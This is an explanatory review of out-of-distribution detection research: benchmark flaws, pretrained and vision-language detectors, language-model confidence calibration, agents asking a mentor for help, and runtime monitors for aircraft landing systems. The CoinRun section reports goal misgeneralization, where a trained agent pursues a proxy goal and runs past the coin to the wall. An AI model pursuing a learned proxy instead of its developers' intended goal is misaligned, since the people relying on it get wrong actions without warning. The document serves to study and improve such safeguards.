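If tests differ only in difficulty, the best detector on one might also be the best on the rest. Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested this in *No True State-of-the-Art?* by comparing softmax confidence, ODIN and a one-layer version of the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of datasets. They used the same network design throughout and no unfamiliar images for tuning.

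| Comparison by AUROC | Pairs won with all the training data | Pairs won with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN over softmax confidence | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over softmax confidence | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

No method won on all 16 pairs, and the ranking of ODIN and Mahalanobis reversed with less training data. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix, which the Mahalanobis detector has to estimate from the training images. For 512 features, that matrix has more than 131,000 distinct entries.

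They also built two artificial datasets of points on a plane to show that such reversals do not always come from implementation details. In one, the unfamiliar points lie far from the training data and far from the boundary between the classes. A classifier is more confident about them than about familiar points, so softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has 100%. In the other, the unfamiliar points lie close to the boundary and near a few stray training points, so confidence has an AUROC of 100% and distance has 32.5%.

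A researcher who reports only a few pairs can therefore make either method look better, even unintentionally. Tajwar and colleagues concluded that the problem as usually posed is too broad, and recommended looking for narrower settings where a method's advantage is consistent. Their experiments used only small images, but later tests with ImageNet had a different problem.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar test sets

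ImageNet's thousand classes cover so many everyday things that it is hard to find photographs without any of them. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the collections that researchers used as unfamiliar inputs. Of the images they could judge, 59.5% in Places, a set of scenes, and 57.0% in Species, a set of plants, animals and fungi, contained an object from an ImageNet class.

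Some collections included whole classes that overlapped with ImageNet's, such as hayfields in Places and hay in ImageNet. Other overlaps were accidental, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky or a zebra among photographs of striped textures.

Good detectors lose points on these images. If 57% of Species images are in fact familiar, a perfect detector set to accept 95% of familiar images would accept about 54% of the collection, and the benchmark would count each accepted image as an error. A better network can also score worse than a weaker one. One photograph shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A strong network confidently recognised the oranges, and the benchmark counted this as a failure. A weaker network mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, so the benchmark counted this as a correct rejection.

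This follows from a strict definition that counts an image as familiar if any ImageNet object is visible in it. A system meant to identify the main subject of a photograph would be right to reject the bat. But the benchmarks' unfamiliar images were supposed to contain no ImageNet objects at all, so including such images was an error.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner test set, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 unfamiliar classes, and checked every image themselves. The best combination of network and detector they found had an FPR@95 of 98% for Galápagos fur seals, which the network often took for sea lions, and 84% for donuts, which it took for bagels. The same combination made few errors on some other classes, so a single average over all 64 would hide how much the results varied by class.

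Another set of tests used 17 kinds of simple artificial image. With a network called ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis detector accepted every plain black, white and grey image as familiar, while softmax confidence rejected them all. The Mahalanobis detector failed more than one of these tests with at least 21 of the 26 networks tested. A covered or broken camera could produce such images, and tests on photographs alone would not reveal the weakness.

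### A shared benchmark

*OpenOOD* aims to make results comparable by having everyone use the same datasets and rules. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended it to ImageNet and compared nearly 40 methods there. For tuning, they set aside unfamiliar images from categories that do not occur in the test, and they reported near-OOD and far-OOD results separately. They also corrected a fault in the first version, where some categories used to train detectors on outliers also appeared in the test. This had turned detection into ordinary classification without anyone noticing.

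No method did best on every dataset. All of them did much worse on a "full-spectrum" test, which counts blurred or otherwise altered pictures of known classes as familiar. A detector that reacts to any change in the images rightly does badly on this test.

Some of the older problems remain. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from the same collection as one of the far-OOD test sets, so a detector could still adapt to that collection's style. Zhang and colleagues also sorted the ImageNet test sets into near and far by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" means little more than that those detectors did poorly. Bitterwolf and colleagues found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of the images they judged from SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets.

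Li and colleagues think classifiers are the wrong tool for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and they regard criticism of benchmarks as too narrow. A better test can still reveal that a classifier lacks the features it needs, even though it does not supply them.

### Mistakes inside ImageNet

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, September 2026) took unfamiliar images from ImageNet's own validation set instead of a second collection. An earlier project had relabelled all 50,000 images in that set and could not assign 2,597 of them to any ImageNet class. Two annotators examined each of these, with help from image searches and a language model's description, and a third joined when they disagreed. This left 655 images of 522 things outside ImageNet's classes, such as a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. These images went through the same collection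 process as the familiar ones, so a detector cannot rely on differences between datasets.

The table shows the overlap that Bitterwolf and colleagues measured and the 2026 results for one strong network, EVA02-L. For each test set, Rozumnyi and colleagues report the result from the best of 21 detectors.

| Unfamiliar test set | Images containing an ImageNet object | Lowest FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 2.5% | 1.2% |
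| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% |
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% |
| NINCO | Removed by hand | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Removed by hand | 65.0% |

The same network appears nearly perfect or nearly useless depending on the test set. Overlap with ImageNet explains some of the variation, but scores also differ widely between the two sets that were checked image by image. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because choosing the best detector for each test set requires knowing the test results.

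The new test set is small, so the margin of error is about four percentage points, but that is far less than the gap to the other sets. The set is also an extreme case, because people had already mistaken its images for ImageNet classes, and more than half show a close relative of the labeled class. The 65% is therefore not an estimate of how often a detector would fail in ordinary use.

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare images with written names. These can flag an image that matches the name of something outside ImageNet better than any ImageNet class. Without any outside names, the lowest FPR@95 was 71.8%. The lowest rate fell to 51.3% when a language model suggested names of about 20 similar things for each ImageNet class, and adding a list of dictionary words made almost no difference. With the correct names of the 522 things, it fell to 6.0%. The best of these models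 could therefore detect nearly all the unfamiliar images, but only when someone had supplied the right names in advance.

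## Did larger models and broader training remove the problem?

Most detectors from 2015 to 2018 relied on networks trained only on the dataset they were meant to classify. Developers now usually start with a large network already trained on a much broader collection (pretraining), then train it further on their own task (fine-tuning). This greatly improved detection on some of the hardest tests, but large networks still treat many unfamiliar inputs as familiar.

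### What pretraining achieved

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain similar small photographs of different things, and earlier detectors struggled to tell them apart. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used vision transformers, image networks based on a language-model design. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. With the Mahalanobis distance as the score, AUROC rose to 96%, from 85% for the best earlier result they knew of. The researchers also scored about 96% when they tried to pick out the CIFAR-10 images by eye.

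Pretraining did not help every network equally. All four networks in the table learned from ImageNet-21k before fine-tuning.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Transformer combined with a ResNet | 91.7% | 96.2% | 92.1% |

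The larger ResNet classified familiar images slightly better than the plain transformer but was worse at detecting unfamiliar ones.

Pretrained networks also needed very few examples of unfamiliar inputs to detect them. With one image from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, AUROC reached 98.7%. On bacterial DNA, Fort and colleagues reported that AUROC rose from 66% to 77% without such examples, but Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio had already reached 75.5% on a test of the same kind.

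These gains did not extend to deliberate attacks. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) found that slightly changing the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image could make a detector of this type accept it as familiar.

### More features, or fewer unfamiliar things?

Broad training helps partly because it makes a network learn more features. The network that Li and colleagues trained on only airplanes, cats and trucks did not have to learn to tell a dog from a cat. Pretraining on thousands of classes teaches such distinctions, and a network can keep many of them after fine-tuning.

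Fort and colleagues illustrated this with photographs of cars, a class absent from CIFAR-100. A small network trained only on CIFAR-100 gave the cars features that overlapped with those of sunflowers and turtles. The fine-tuned transformer placed them in a separate cluster, far from both. Before fine-tuning, the same transformer could already separate the three groups, but its distance score did not mark the cars as unusual.

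Pretraining also leaves fewer things that are truly new to the network. ImageNet-21k contains many images of dogs, trucks and airplanes, so the pretraining data included the CIFAR-10 classes even though the fine-tuning data did not.

Li and colleagues found evidence of this effect when they compared 54 networks on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's thousand classes. Up to about 75% accuracy, networks that classified familiar images better also detected unfamiliar ones better. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, had much higher AUROCs than others of similar accuracy.

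A detector that benefits in this way can still be useful. If most of the images sent to a food classifier by mistake are selfies, the network's earlier training on faces helps detect them. But earlier training may not help detect a new disease or a component that nobody has photographed.

### Detecting the unfamiliar by name

Vision-language models learn from images paired with text. CLIP, a widely used example, learned from 400 million pairs from the internet. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes these models as having one network for images and another for text, both producing features in a shared space. The model classifies a photograph by comparing the photograph's features with those of each class name, without any further training on the task.

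Softmax then turns the similarities, each divided by a constant T, into probabilities. Suppose an image of an airplane has a similarity of 0.20 to "cat" and 0.19 to "dog", and T is 0.01. With only those two names, the model gives cat a probability of 73%. If a developer adds the name "airplane", with a similarity of 0.30, the combined probability of cat and dog falls below 0.01%, so a detector can easily flag the image.

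Fort and colleagues tested this approach by giving CLIP the names of the familiar CIFAR-100 classes and of the CIFAR-10 classes it had to detect as unfamiliar. It reached an AUROC of 94.8% without using any images from either dataset's training set. However, this method relied on having the names of the unfamiliar classes in advance.

Without such a list, a developer can use only the familiar names or have another model guess the unfamiliar ones. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) prompts a multimodal language model, which accepts both images and text, to name things similar to the familiar classes and things very different from them. In the test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, though, the correct names worked far better than suggested ones.

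Vision-language models can also fail on specialised images. *ICONIC-444* (2026) introduced a dataset of 3.1 million industrial images and tested CLIP on one of its simpler tasks. CLIP classified only 20.3% of the familiar images correctly, and CLIP-based detectors performed poorly. The paper concluded that CLIP and similar models cannot be a universal solution, because they fail on specialised data outside their training distribution.

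One reason is that a model may recognise an object but miss the detail that matters. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that CLIP-type models capture what an industrial part is more than whether it has a defect. Such a model can therefore represent a scratched part almost the same way as a clean one, even though the scratch is what an inspection system should detect.

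*OODBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that all of them also lost accuracy on unfamiliar images. On one set of unfamiliar images, LLaVA-NeXT, an eight-billion-parameter model, was right 47% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark measures accuracy, so it does not show whether the models gave any warning that they might be wrong. The paper argues that larger models will not solve the problem, but results from fairly small models are weak evidence for that.

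### What remained in larger image networks

The table gives FPR@95 using two scores, softmax confidence and the largest logit, for five of the 14 ImageNet networks that Li and colleagues tested.

| Network | New classes, confidence | New classes, largest logit | Textures, confidence | Textures, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
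| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 71.0% | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 68.6% | 68.5% | 54.3% | 44.1% |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The last network, a very large transformer pretrained on internet images, clearly outperformed the others, but it still accepted 45% of the images from new classes even with the largest logit as the score. FPR@95 with softmax confidence averaged 66.5% across all 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets. That average overstates the failure rate of the best current networks because several of the 14 are old or small.

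Better scores could recover only part of the loss. In their oracle experiment, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled familiar and unfamiliar images, and they repeated this with 12 networks of different sizes. The oracle's error on new classes shrank very slowly as networks grew, and its AUROC was below 95% even with the largest network.

Larger networks had more of the information needed to detect unfamiliar inputs, but detectors still could not make full use of it. The best of six practical detectors did worse than the oracle at every network size.

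Li and colleagues also tested a language model, BART, on pairs of sentences. It did worse than most of the image networks, accepting about 95% of the pairs from SNLI. For QNLI, the paper's text reports about 92%, but its detailed results range from 83% to 88%. BART dates from 2020 and is small by current standards, so these figures do not describe the language models people use today.

### Are language models less sure when they don't know?

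It is hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for a large language model. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text, which they usually do not publish, and then train it further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Plaut points out that a situation absent from the later training may still be common in the original text. Researchers therefore often study a model's uncertainty instead.

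A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, using softmax to give each possible next token a probability. Plaut and collaborators studied these probabilities in 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They asked each model for only the letter of its answer and took the probability of the most likely letter as its confidence.

| | Models trained only to predict text | Models trained further for chat |
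|---|---|---|
| Is confidence well calibrated? | Yes | No |
| Does calibration improve in more capable models? | Yes | No |
| Does higher confidence predict a right answer? | Yes | Yes |
| Does that prediction improve in more capable models? | Yes | Yes |

Plaut and collaborators found the same calibration pattern that earlier work had found in text-only models. They concluded that training for chat distorts uncertainty information without erasing it. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found something similar in image classifiers, whose confidence was misleading as a percentage but useful for ranking predictions.

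Every question in the study had one correct option, so the results do not show whether confidence falls when a question has no answer, such as one about the capital of an invented country. A model that is less sure about difficult questions could still be very sure about meaningless ones. Choosing a letter is also much simpler than the long tasks that language models now do.

Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model can stop or write that it does not know. Plaut's experiment with simulated software tasks suggests that instructions affect how readily it stops. Telling the models that they were allowed to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3, less than half the gain from listing the conditions under which they must quit. Listing the conditions raised the average score of the proprietary Gemini, Claude and GPT models by 0.64. But the tasks tested whether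 models would avoid risky actions, which can be entirely familiar to them.

### The coin that moved

An agent chooses a series of actions, so an unnoticed change can lead it to take many wrong ones. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) write in *Can you trust your Agent?* that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, "fail silently" in situations very different from training. They also found it difficult to tell harmless unfamiliar events from dangerous ones. An unfamiliar input to a classifier can be defined as one from a class absent from training, but there is no equally clear definition for an agent.

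*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts on the left of each level and must jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin, which earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand wall, still jumping and avoiding enemies competently.

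In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an agent could ask for help. They trained one agent with the coin at the right, and a second, the mentor, with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with the coin moved. Whenever it asked for help, the mentor chose its next action.

Five of the rules for asking used the probabilities or logits of the agent's actions. For example, the agent might ask when its most likely action had a lower probability than in 80% of training situations. All five rules improved the agent's results, but the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin.

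Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, a detector that learns only from familiar examples and flags observations that differ from them. It did better than the five rules when applied to the agent's internal features. But asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did about as well.

To find out what better rules could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with the coin moved. The helper that received the game's images requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the first agent's internal features requested help 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was absent. It had learned to request help near ledges, where coins often lay. They concluded that the agent's features did not represent the coin at all, so no detector that relied on them could register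 that the coin had moved.

Plaut describes a follow-up led by Pavel Czempin in 2026, in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level as soon as the agent asks for help. The baseline was a rule that decides at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. An ensemble and two versions of the one-class detector did no better than this baseline when they asked equally often. A threshold on the probability of the agent's most likely action did better, and so did asking at random at each step.

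Asking with a fixed probability at each step succeeds because the agent is more likely to ask in levels that take longer. If the probability is 1% per step, the agent has a 39% chance of asking in a level that takes 50 steps and a 99% chance in one that takes 500. Most of the help therefore goes to levels where the agent has missed the coin and is stuck at the wall. This works because waiting at the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, help would often come too late.

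The methods also differed only modestly. Average rewards ranged from roughly 8 to 10 out of 10, probably because an agent running to the right often touches the coin by accident. Plaut suggests that the detectors did poorly because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those in most OOD tests.

Broader training can prevent this failure. The 2021 study found that the failure became rarer as the coin appeared in random places more often during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. But the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem. In a less artificial task, developers may not know which feature of the training environment they have kept constant.

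*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) presents a training method that reduces this dependence on foresight. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the most it could have got. Suppose one training level in 1,000 has the coin in an unusual place. Ignoring that coin barely lowers the agent's average reward, but its regret on that level is large, so a method that favours high-regret levels will train the agent on it often. The researchers proved that an ideal version of this training prevents the failure in the setting they studied. Current versions made the failure less common but did not eliminate it. Training must also include some levels that distinguish the two goals.

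### Monitors for landing aircraft

Safety-critical systems cannot always use the largest networks, because they may need to produce answers quickly on limited hardware. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested a small network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. It made an error on about 20% of the 2,212 synthetic test images, which showed 79 runways that were not in its training data.

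They added three runtime monitors, which check the system while it is in use and can reject an image. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are within the range the system was designed for. Another compares the image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and complexity with those of the training images. The third checks for unusual values inside the network.

Checking whether an input falls within a system's design conditions is different from checking whether it falls within the training distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* illustrates this with road signs. A Chinese sign is outside the intended conditions of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is within them but may hardly appear in the training data.

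The table is calculated from Dario and colleagues' results. A monitor that rejected images at random would average the same percentage in both columns.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of the network's errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and angle | 20.5% | 23% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 20% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 20% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

Only the monitor of the network's internal values did much better than rejecting images at random. Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected correctly handled images amounting to 31% of the test set. Among the images they accepted, the error rate was still almost 18%.

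Dario and colleagues then added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images. The monitor of internal values missed between 66% and 94% of the network's errors, depending on the type and strength of the distortion. The monitor of image properties caught every error under strong noise, but only because it rejected every image. Under medium frosted-glass blur, it missed 85% of the errors.

The researchers chose simple monitors to illustrate how different types can work together, and they judged each image separately, although a real landing would supply a sequence of images. More advanced monitors might do better. Dario and colleagues concluded that systems with these monitors reject too many usable images to be deployed where safety is critical, and that reducing the number of wrongly rejected images remains a major open challenge for all three types of monitor.
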